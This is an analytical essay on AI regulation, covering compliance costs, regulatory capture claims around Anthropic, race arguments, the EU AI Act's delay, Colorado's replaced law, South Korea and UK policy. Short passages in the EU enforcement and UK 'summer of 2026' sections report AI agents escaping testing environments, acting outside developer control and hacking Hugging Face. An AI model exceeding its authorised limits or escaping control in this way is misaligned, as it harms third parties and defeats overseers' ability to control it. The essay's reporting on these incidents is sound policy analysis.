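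Compliance costs can also grow with the number of uses and updates. Rinehart quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball on a Texas bill that, as it stood in early 2025, would have required developers to write reports on their models and deployers to assess each separate use. Firms would have had to update these documents after every substantial modification, and Ball said advanced language models are modified that much almost monthly.

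Even some supporters of AI regulation accept that regulation can burden small firms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Among small banks, 90% reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines. Cost increases were therefore widespread, but the figure doesn't show how large they were for a typical bank.

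Legislators can reduce the problem for small deployers by placing duties on developers, although these duties still weigh on small developers. If the maker of the CV tool tests it once for $200,000 and has 1,000 customers, the cost is $200 per customer. If each customer has to commission its own test at the same price, each pays $200,000 and the total is $200 million.

Exempting small firms is more direct, but it gives firms just under the limit a reason to stop growing. It can also leave out the firms that most need a rule. In Shavell's model of firms that can't pay for the harm they cause, those with the fewest assets have the least reason to take care.

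Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, grants that large restaurant chains probably comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants, but notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that fixed costs don't always destroy competition. It is weaker evidence about advanced AI, where one developer can serve customers everywhere and computing costs alone keep most firms out.

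If the fixed-cost argument is right, fewer small firms should start up in regulated lines of business than in similar unregulated ones. Steady entry by small firms after a costly law took effect would count against it.

### Fifty sets of rules

A firm that sells across the United States may have to comply with many state laws at once. If each of ten states required its own $50,000 set of documents, the total would be $500,000, or 10% of revenue for a firm with $5 million in sales. Rinehart reports that one tracking service counted 636 state AI bills in 2024 and that 444 were already pending by early February 2025.

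Those counts exaggerate the burden because most bills fail. The cost of the laws that pass depends on how they fit together:

- If ten states have the same rule, a firm can do most of the work once.
- If they differ only in strictness, it can follow the strictest rule everywhere. That gives one state influence over the whole country, but it avoids ten versions of the product.
- If one state requires what another forbids, the firm needs separate products or has to leave a state.

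New York City requires a bias audit of hiring software, and Colorado and Connecticut will require notices in 2027. These requirements are cumulative, but a software maker can comply with all of them. Relying on existing law would also leave companies with rules that vary by state, since states have their own discrimination, privacy and injury laws.

A single federal standard would do more to reduce the patchwork of state rules if it replaced them than if it set a floor, which would let states add stricter rules. The patchwork argument would be stronger if firms withdrew products from particular states because of conflicting duties, and weaker if they mostly adopted one nationwide standard at little extra cost.

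### Amodei, Sacks and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. A strict rule that costs a large company money can still benefit it if the rule costs smaller rivals proportionately more. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for more than a year. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

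Amodei proposed a much stronger federal law in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation for frontier AI with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced systems. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the plan, adds that risk assessments would cover models a company uses only internally.

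Amodei wants these duties to be compulsory because he thinks commercial rivalry can push companies towards lower standards. In his view, "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Under a voluntary system, a careful company may lose customers to a careless one, and a law that binds both removes that disadvantage.

Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. He argued that it imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are adopting.

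The strength of this objection depends on which models the law would cover. According to Kahn, Amodei said in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt firms with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models. A federal law with similar limits would exclude most small custom models and avoid most of the costs that worry Sacks.

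Those limits are hard to maintain as models become cheaper to train. Abiri reports that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022. If a law applies above a certain level of spending, equally capable models will fall below the threshold as they become cheaper. If it applies above a certain level of capability, which Parekh says is the method Amodei now prefers for slowing the development of the most advanced models, it will cover smaller and smaller developers. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that users can download and modify. Covering those models would address that concern but raise Sacks's objection again.

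Capture can also produce weak rules. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the bill would have let outside evaluators certify themselves and required the Commerce Department to get a court order to block a dangerous model. The bill would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI without letting the department set its own standards, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules later. That would have given up the flexibility, described in the option example, to tighten the rules as evidence arrived.

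Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected. According to Parekh, Amodei's November plan would make federal law mostly a floor for the states and would not shield compliant companies from liability. The October draft looks more like self-protection than the November plan does, but it protected Anthropic mainly from the government, whereas Sacks's theory is about protection from startups.

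In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports regulation but doesn't want Amodei to set its terms, because Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This objection would apply even if Amodei were entirely sincere.

A law's effects are easier to observe than the motives behind it. If drafters removed the exemptions for small firms and the leading companies then gained market share, that would support Sacks's claim. If the law delayed the leading companies while new competitors kept entering the market, that would be evidence against it.

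### Can regulation help innovation?

In the arguments so far, regulation is a cost that its benefits may or may not justify. Under the Porter hypothesis, it can sometimes pay for itself. As Abiri explains, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovations that partly or more than fully offset the cost of compliance. Suppose a rule costs a factory 10 but leads its engineers to a process that saves 4. The rule has encouraged innovation but still costs the factory 6, and the factory would gain overall only if the savings exceeded 10.

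A sceptic might ask why a firm would need a law to find such large savings. Managers may overlook them, or each firm may hope a rival will pay for research that everybody can copy. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. This supports the modest version of the hypothesis better than the version in which firms profit from regulation.

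In AI, a compulsory bias test might show the maker of the CV tool that graduation year is a poor guide to job performance, and lead it to build a better product. Abiri's closest example is IBM, which says that standards for recording where data came from reduced its clearance time for outside data by 58%. But IBM attributed this to its own governance programme, so the example suggests that good records can benefit a firm but doesn't show that a firm needs a law to keep them. The hypothesis would fail for an AI law that led firms to do more paperwork without improving their products.

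**Legal certainty.** A firm that doesn't know what a court will require may delay an investment it would make under a clear rule, even a strict one. Eguiluz and colleagues think the EU's regulatory sandboxes can help, because officials tell firms what compliance involves while a product is still in testing. Abiri adds an example from medicine, where the median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. That shows the value of a well-resourced regulator with deadlines, but because it compares slow review with faster review, it doesn't show how quickly firms would move with no review. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets, not AI.

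A new statute can also create uncertainty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points to a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks that four years later still lacked a settled definition of the incidents firms must report. Rinehart makes a similar complaint about a Virginia bill, because courts would have had to define key terms such as "consequential decisions". The certainty argument therefore favours precise rules, whether in an AI law or in guidance on existing law, and does not support an AI law that would leave firms uncertain for years.

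**Trust.** Buyers who can't tell safe AI from unsafe AI may pay less for both, which makes careful development unprofitable. A compulsory minimum standard can fix this if buyers believe somebody enforces it. Eguiluz and colleagues think safety rules made flying safer and also gave the public confidence in it. Private certification might achieve the same at lower cost. If the trust argument is right, customers will adopt AI more readily where rules protect them, so equally fast adoption in unregulated uses would count against it.

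Anu Bradford, a law professor, calls the choice between digital regulation and innovation a "false choice". According to Abiri, Bradford accepts that Europe's rules impose real costs, especially on smaller firms, but blames Europe's weakness in technology mostly on shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Some rules, such as the EU Digital Markets Act's limits on the power of the largest platforms, may even help new firms.

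Bradford's argument is a good answer to people who blame privacy law for Europe's lack of technology giants. It doesn't establish how much a particular rule costs, since a rule that explains little of a large gap can still be expensive. The argument would be in doubt if European firms with plenty of capital and skilled staff fell behind similar firms elsewhere soon after a new rule began to apply.

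### Racing rivals by deregulating

Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) notes that advocates of deregulation tend to say it is needed to keep pace with China. Sacks made this argument in August 2026, saying that "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers, would create long queues and handicap the United States against a rival without the same constraints.

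In the most detailed reply to the race argument, Abiri says it works only if dropping safeguards speeds up development noticeably, the resulting lead lasts, and being ahead improves security more than the missing safeguards reduce it.

In a simple model of how these conditions interact, two countries each decide whether to drop their safeguards. If one drops them, it gains an advantage worth 3 and its rival loses 3, but each country also loses 2 from the resulting accidents and misuse.

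| | Rival keeps safeguards | Rival drops safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Country keeps safeguards** | 0 | −5 |
| **Country drops safeguards** | 1 | −4 |

The country is better off by 1 if it drops its safeguards, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop them and end up at −4 when they could have had 0. Abiri calls this trap "mutually assured deregulation", and with these numbers neither country can escape it alone. But if the advantage is worth only 1, dropping safeguards always leaves a country worse off by 1, so it should keep them even if its rival doesn't.

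Abiri thinks the advantage is small because AI leads disappear quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though American companies had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. But the same figures can support Sacks, because if a lead is only a few months long, a delay of 60 to 90 days could use up much of it. Abiri also acknowledges that a short lead could still be valuable if a country used it to gain something permanent.

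China also regulates AI, so it is hard to describe it as an unregulated rival. Since 2023 it has required security assessments before companies offer certain generative AI services to the public, and Abiri reports that this delayed a chatbot from the technology company Baidu by about six months. Chinese developers narrowed the gap while these rules were in force, though they might have narrowed it faster without them. The government had also dropped blanket licensing from its draft rules, apparently to help the industry. China therefore offers some evidence that a country can catch up while regulating, and some evidence that international competition leads governments to weaken their rules.

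Amodei accepts part of the race argument. He opposes a general pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep restricting exports to China while it seeks an agreement on safety. Abiri doubts that export controls will preserve a lead for long, because Chinese firms have responded by developing their own chips and using computing power more efficiently.

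A lasting American lead that clearly came from lighter rules would be evidence against Abiri's argument, while continued progress by Chinese companies under compulsory pre-release checks would be evidence against Sacks's. Either result would matter mostly for rules on frontier models, because a bias audit of a CV tool doesn't slow down anyone training those models.

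## Case histories: governments that wrote AI-specific laws

The EU, Colorado and South Korea have all passed broad AI laws with duties for hiring software. Only South Korea's duties have started, and its government has suspended the fines. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws for the developers of the most advanced models.

### How the EU's AI Act works

The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk they pose, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. Legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties starting on different dates:

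- **Banned practices** include systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or score them unfairly. The bans have applied since February 2025.
- **High-risk systems** are either stand-alone tools for listed uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, or safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The original starting dates were August 2026 for stand-alone tools and August 2027 for products.
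- **Transparency rules** require chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and require labels on deepfakes. They started in August 2026.
- **General-purpose models** need technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. These duties began in August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm.

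Most other AI systems carry hardly any duties.

Besides checking its training data for bias, the maker of the CV tool would have to manage risks throughout the tool's life, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and security, and run a quality management system. It would then declare that the tool complies and register it in an EU database. Developers of most stand-alone systems assess compliance themselves, without an outside inspector.

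Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. This requirement applies mainly to public bodies and to firms that score people for credit or insurance, so it probably wouldn't cover the retail chain. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is still working on the form for these assessments and will take comments until 15 January 2027.

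### Waiting for the standards

Engineers need more detail than the word "appropriate" gives them. EU product law usually leaves that detail to harmonised standards, which two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a firm following it meets the legal duties the standard covers. A firm can also comply without following a standard, but it has to devise its own method and may have to defend it to a regulator.

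The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by April 2025. In a newsletter post, Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the standards, the standards bodies' limited resources, and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse committees in European standardisation. Another cause he lists is that some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work.

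In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that if national members approved a draft at the consultation stage, it could skip the final vote, with any comments left for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure.

It still wasn't fast enough. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, on quality management, on 12 July 2026, three weeks before the high-risk duties were due to start. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission listed it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one part of a broader set. A quality management standard can help the maker of the CV tool organise its testing, but it won't set the acceptable level of bias.

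By then lawmakers had postponed the deadline. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives two main reasons. Standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the duties. Lawmakers thought that starting in August 2026 would have raised the cost of compliance too much. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into products on 2 August 2028.

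The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the readiness of standards and other support (A&O Shearman, 2026), but lawmakers chose fixed dates. Firms can plan around fixed dates, but if the remaining standards are late again, the EU will have to enforce the duties without them or postpone again.

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the stand-alone duties would have begun. Developers that had spent a year preparing got no reward for it and would have saved money by ignoring the deadline. If lawmakers postponed duties this late again, firms would learn to wait before preparing.

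Some systems may avoid the duties for longer. A developer that lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A CV tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the developer's duties for years if its maker made no significant design changes. But AI products are normally updated often, and those updates would bring many systems back under the Act.

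### What else the amendment changed

Several changes to the Act had little to do with missing standards. Firms used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they only have to take measures to support it. All small and medium-sized firms can now use a simplified quality management system, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest. The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, so features meant only for convenience or efficiency don't make a product high-risk.

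The AI Act has also become somewhat less uniform across sectors. Lawmakers moved AI in machinery out of its main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The Commission can also remove particular AI Act duties for other products where sectoral law already gives the same protection.

Other changes made the Act stricter or easier to enforce. Lawmakers added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. They also expanded the powers of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. For the AI systems it supervises, mainly those built by the same company as the underlying model, the office can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These changes support the warning in National Law Review's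 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that companies should not treat the amendment as a broad pause.

### Enforcement in the EU so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office can demand documents, test a model, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is the same as for high-risk systems. For the year before that, companies had to comply but the office couldn't punish them. During that year, the European Commission held technical discussions with developers about how they assess and reduce risk.

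On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then, and took the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready.

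In an earlier and more serious case, in July, an AI agent from OpenAI acting outside the company's control hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit responsible for evaluating such models had 36 staff.

By October the Commission was looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act was designed largely for products on the market, and an agent can cause damage before its developer sells it. The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk also describes an open letter in which safety groups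 and researchers ask the Commission to check what companies report about themselves and to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

The AI Office has shown in these few months that it can get a company to answer questions about an accident, which no European regulator could have done under voluntary principles alone. Its record does not yet show that the rules make models safer. There is no enforcement record for hiring tools, and many national authorities may not be ready to enforce the rules. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, its announcement of the August start, the European Commission reminds member states that enforcement depends on authorities with adequate resources.

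### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, was the first American state law to put broad duties on the developers and deployers of high-risk AI. It was due to take effect in February 2026. According to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, legislators had been trying to revise it ever since the governor signed it, but could agree only on a delay to 30 June 2026.

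On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* sets out its four constitutional claims:

- The act forced companies to speak and restricted speech according to its content, in breach of the First Amendment.
- It regulated companies outside Colorado and burdened trade between states.
- Key provisions were too vague.
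- It violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

Two weeks later, the federal government asked to join the case, the first time it had intervened against a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department argued mainly that the act violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups but exempted some discrimination intended to increase diversity.

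The case never tested those arguments against a law in force. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Such an order keeps things as they are while a case continues and doesn't decide whether the law is constitutional. Colorado's attorney general also said he wouldn't enforce the act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued, the governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189.

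The duties in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* compare with those in the 2024 act as follows:

| | 2024 act (never applied) | Replacement (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| **Systems covered** | "High-risk" AI that is a substantial factor in an important decision | Automated tools that "materially influence" an important decision |
| **Preventing discrimination** | Developer and deployer must take reasonable care | No separate duty; discrimination law applies |
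| **Risk management** | Deployer runs a risk programme and assesses the system's impact every year | None |
| **Information for the deployer** | Developer explains uses, data, limits and how it tested for bias | Developer explains uses, types of data, known limits and how to use the tool |
| **Notice to the person** | Before the decision | Before the decision; a prominent public notice is enough |
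| **After a bad outcome** | Reasons, a chance to correct data, and an appeal to a human if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, a chance to correct data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| **Discovered discrimination** | Developer and deployer report it to the attorney general | No duty to report |
| **Enforcement** | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

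The replacement law's most useful provision for the bookkeeper is human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply accept the tool's output. But an employer can argue that reviewing thousands of rejections isn't commercially reasonable. The bookkeeper could also ask for the tool's name and data sources, and have a wrong graduation year corrected, though the right to correction doesn't cover scores or predictions.

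The replacement also changes who pays when a discrimination claim succeeds. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their contracts with AI suppliers immediately, because this rule is new. A developer is liable only for uses it intended or advertised. If the retail chain pasted CVs into a chatbot that nobody had offered as a hiring tool, the chain alone would be liable.

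The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new act's first financial year, assuming the work would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. The act applies for only half that year, but the department also has to write detailed rules before January. From January 2028, it must report each year on how many cases it brought and how often firms fixed violations after a warning. The reporting duty expires at the start of 2030, so it will produce only two reports unless legislators extend it.

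Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that xAI's case was still pending and could delay the new law too. Because the 2024 act never applied, it provides no evidence on whether a duty of reasonable care reduces discrimination or drives small firms out of the state. Some companies may have tested their tools or reconsidered doing business in Colorado because they expected the act to take effect, but those reactions would show only what firms did while its future was in doubt.

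### South Korea: on time, without fines

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it covers AI across industries. Its category of "high-impact" AI includes systems used in healthcare, energy, loans and hiring. Companies that provide such systems must tell users about the AI, manage its risks, be able to explain its results, and have people supervise it. Providers of generative AI must label its output, and large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country.

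Much of the act promotes the industry through support for research, data centres and small firms. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, compared with millions of euros under the EU's Act. The Ministry of Science and ICT announced that it would impose no fines for at least a year after the act took effect, and would investigate only in exceptional cases such as deaths or serious violations of rights.

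Minbyun, a Korean association of human-rights lawyers, objected that the "users" whom the act protects are often organisations such as hospitals and banks, while the patients and borrowers whom their decisions affect get much less protection. On that reading, a retail chain that only bought the CV tool might owe the rejected bookkeeper nothing under the act.

South Korea's experience shows that a government can start a broad AI law on time. It is weaker evidence on whether such a law changes what companies do, because most of them could ignore it in 2026 at almost no cost. If the ministry starts imposing fines in 2027, researchers will be able to compare companies' behaviour before and after. But the maximum fine is $20,000, so a large company might not change much, and that result would be little evidence about the effect of the EU's much larger penalties.

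### Narrow laws for the most advanced models

California's first, more ambitious bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from much of the industry. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure and has been in force since January 2026.

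SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only a few companies can afford to reach. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

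The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that narrowed the act and brought it much closer to California's law. The final version has the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours and limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

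Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to have annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits address a weakness in California's approach, where the public mostly has to trust a company's own account of whether it follows its framework.

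None of these three laws covers the CV tool or forces a company to get permission before it releases a model, which helps explain why they survived. They affect a handful of rich companies that had mostly begun to publish safety frameworks anyway, so the extra cost was low and the laws had few opponents. Their survival is therefore poor evidence that they work. It may only show that legislators had removed the provisions companies most disliked.

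California's law will produce some useful records. From 2027 the state must publish annual summaries of the incident reports it receives, and outsiders can already compare a company's published framework with its behaviour. But the reports may miss important events. One category of incident is a loss of control that causes death or injury, so if an agent broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the break-in might not count unless it fell into another category.

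Researchers will find it very hard to answer the central question about these laws, which is whether they make catastrophes less likely. Suppose a state had a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year and a law cut this to 1%. Its chance of getting through ten years without one would be about 90% with the law and 82% without it, so researchers could learn almost nothing from ten years without a catastrophe. They will have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether companies find and fix dangerous faults earlier.

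### Premature laws or successful lobbying?

The retreats in Brussels and Colorado have two common explanations. One is that legislators wrote broad ex ante rules before anyone knew how to measure compliance, then discovered the problem as the deadline approached. The other is that companies and their political allies stopped the rules before the public could see whether they worked. The first explanation suggests writing narrower laws later, while the second suggests protecting the existing ones from pressure.

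The EU's delay fits the first explanation quite well, because both the standards and the national authorities were late. Companies had also lobbied for a delay. In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause of both the high-risk duties and the rules for general-purpose models. They got a 16-month delay for stand-alone high-risk systems and a one-year delay for products, but the rules for general-purpose models started on time. The richest AI companies would probably have done better if lobbying alone had decided the outcome.

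However, missing standards can't explain every change. The duty to train staff had applied since February 2025 and didn't depend on a technical standard. The European Parliament and Council weakened it because firms had told them that a strict duty didn't suit every company and was a burden on smaller ones. The change could be a sensible response to experience or a concession to the firms that complained. The amendment includes no measurements of what the old duty cost or whether it had improved anyone's understanding of AI.

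The two explanations can also overlap, because companies help write the standards. A delay may give them time to lobby, and they may cite a committee's slow progress as a reason to ask for one. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the standards process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request doesn't show that any company slowed the work, but outsiders would need that transparency to find out whether one did.

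The evidence for political pressure is stronger in Colorado. The state abolished the duty of care, though it could have delayed it again if it only needed more time. The Justice Department had attacked that duty in a lawsuit, and an executive order from President Trump had already made state AI laws a target.

But the lawsuit can't be the whole explanation, because attempts to rewrite the act began two years before it was filed. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 act, also sponsored the replacement, which had broad support from both parties. He may have concluded that the old duties were unworkable or that a weaker law was the best he could still get, and the voting record is consistent with both.

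Neither explanation shows that the duties would have failed. Because the standards were late, firms might not have been able to comply cheaply in August 2026, but the duties could still have been useful once the standards existed. Companies oppose both good and bad rules, so evidence of lobbying does not show whether these duties would have worked.

The next deadline, in December 2027, should be easier to interpret. If the main standards are ready well before then and the EU still postpones the high-risk duties, unfinished standards will no longer be a good excuse. If the duties start on time, researchers will finally be able to measure how they affect the companies that must comply and the applicants the rules are meant to protect.

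## Case histories: governments that relied on existing law

The EU and Colorado wrote broad duties for AI and then delayed or dropped them. Governments that relied on existing law have instead tended to add binding rules for one use of AI after another. The UK is the most instructive case because it deliberately chose a light-touch approach, promised to depart from it, and has hesitated ever since.

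### The UK's five principles

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, with five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest harmful decisions. Existing regulators would apply them in their own fields, so the medicines regulator would deal with diagnostic software and the Financial Conduct Authority with lending. Ministers created no AI regulator and gave the principles no legal force. They expected to later give regulators a duty to consider the principles, but never did.

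People's protection therefore depended on general law. That law is fairly strong for the bookkeeper rejected by the CV tool. The Equality Act 2010 bars an employer from using a practice that puts an age group at a particular disadvantage, even unintentionally, unless the employer can justify it. Under data protection law, a firm that makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement must tell the person, let them contest the decision and provide human intervention on request.

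That second rule applies because a decision is automated, so it is AI-specific regulation inside a general privacy law. British law has therefore always been less technology-neutral than the white paper's reputation suggests. Parliament loosened the rule in 2025, and firms can now make such decisions in more circumstances as long as they keep the safeguards.

Existing regulators have also done some useful work. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited several makers of recruitment tools and published its findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's sex or ethnicity from their names. The office made almost 300 recommendations. An auditor can examine how a tool works, which a rejected applicant can't do. But the audits were voluntary, and a company with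 something to hide would have had good reason to refuse.

### The promised bill

Labour promised stricter rules before it won the 2024 election. Its manifesto, quoted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026), committed to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Weeks later, in the July King's Speech, which lists the laws a new government plans to pass, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

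No bill followed, and the King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention one. According to Jones, the government had spread its digital policy across many bills on other subjects, such as policing, cybersecurity and health data.

The manifesto also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and the government kept that promise. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan said he was proud to have banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. Such a ban is much easier to pass than a law on frontier models because the victims are identifiable, few people defend the conduct, and no important company will leave the country over it.

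### Gaps the government found in its own law

A policing plan in the May 2026 speech counts against the view that existing law is enough. The Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) describes a Police Reform Bill with a new legal framework for police use of facial recognition "and similar technologies". The Bill would clarify when police can justify using them and create a single expert body for advice and oversight.

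British police had been using facial recognition for years under their common-law powers, within limits set by human-rights, data protection and equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. New guidance followed, but the government has now decided that guidance isn't enough. It wants to legislate partly to give the public and police confidence in the technology, so it expects a clear law to make the technology easier to use as well as safer.

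This is good evidence of a gap, because the government that found it would have preferred not to find one. It is weaker evidence about private companies, because human-rights law requires the state to have a clear legal basis before it intrudes on privacy, while a retail chain needs no such basis to buy a CV tool. The planned framework covers law enforcement, so a shop that scans its customers' faces would stay under general privacy law.

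The other plan deals with existing laws that are too strict. The Regulating for Growth Bill would let ministers relax or suspend rules for supervised trials of new products, including AI, in any part of the economy. If a trial succeeded, they could quickly make the change permanent. The Prime Minister's Office gives the example of British shipping law, which assumes that a master and crew are on board, so it is unclear how it applies to a ship that steers itself. Lessig saw hidden assumptions like this in laws written before the internet, but those left people unprotected, while this one obstructs a new technology.

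The same bill would strengthen the duty of some regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive, to consider economic growth, and would let ministers tell them what growth means in their field. The government says the regulators' core duties will still come first. Even so, the change exposes a weakness in relying on existing regulators. Their independence and priorities help protect the public, and a government can alter both without mentioning AI.

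### The summer of 2026

In 2026, several AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did things their operators hadn't intended. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament in September, mentions incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The statement also reports that the length of cyber tasks such models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

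Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that Narayan told an audience at Labour's autumn conference that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build one and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model.

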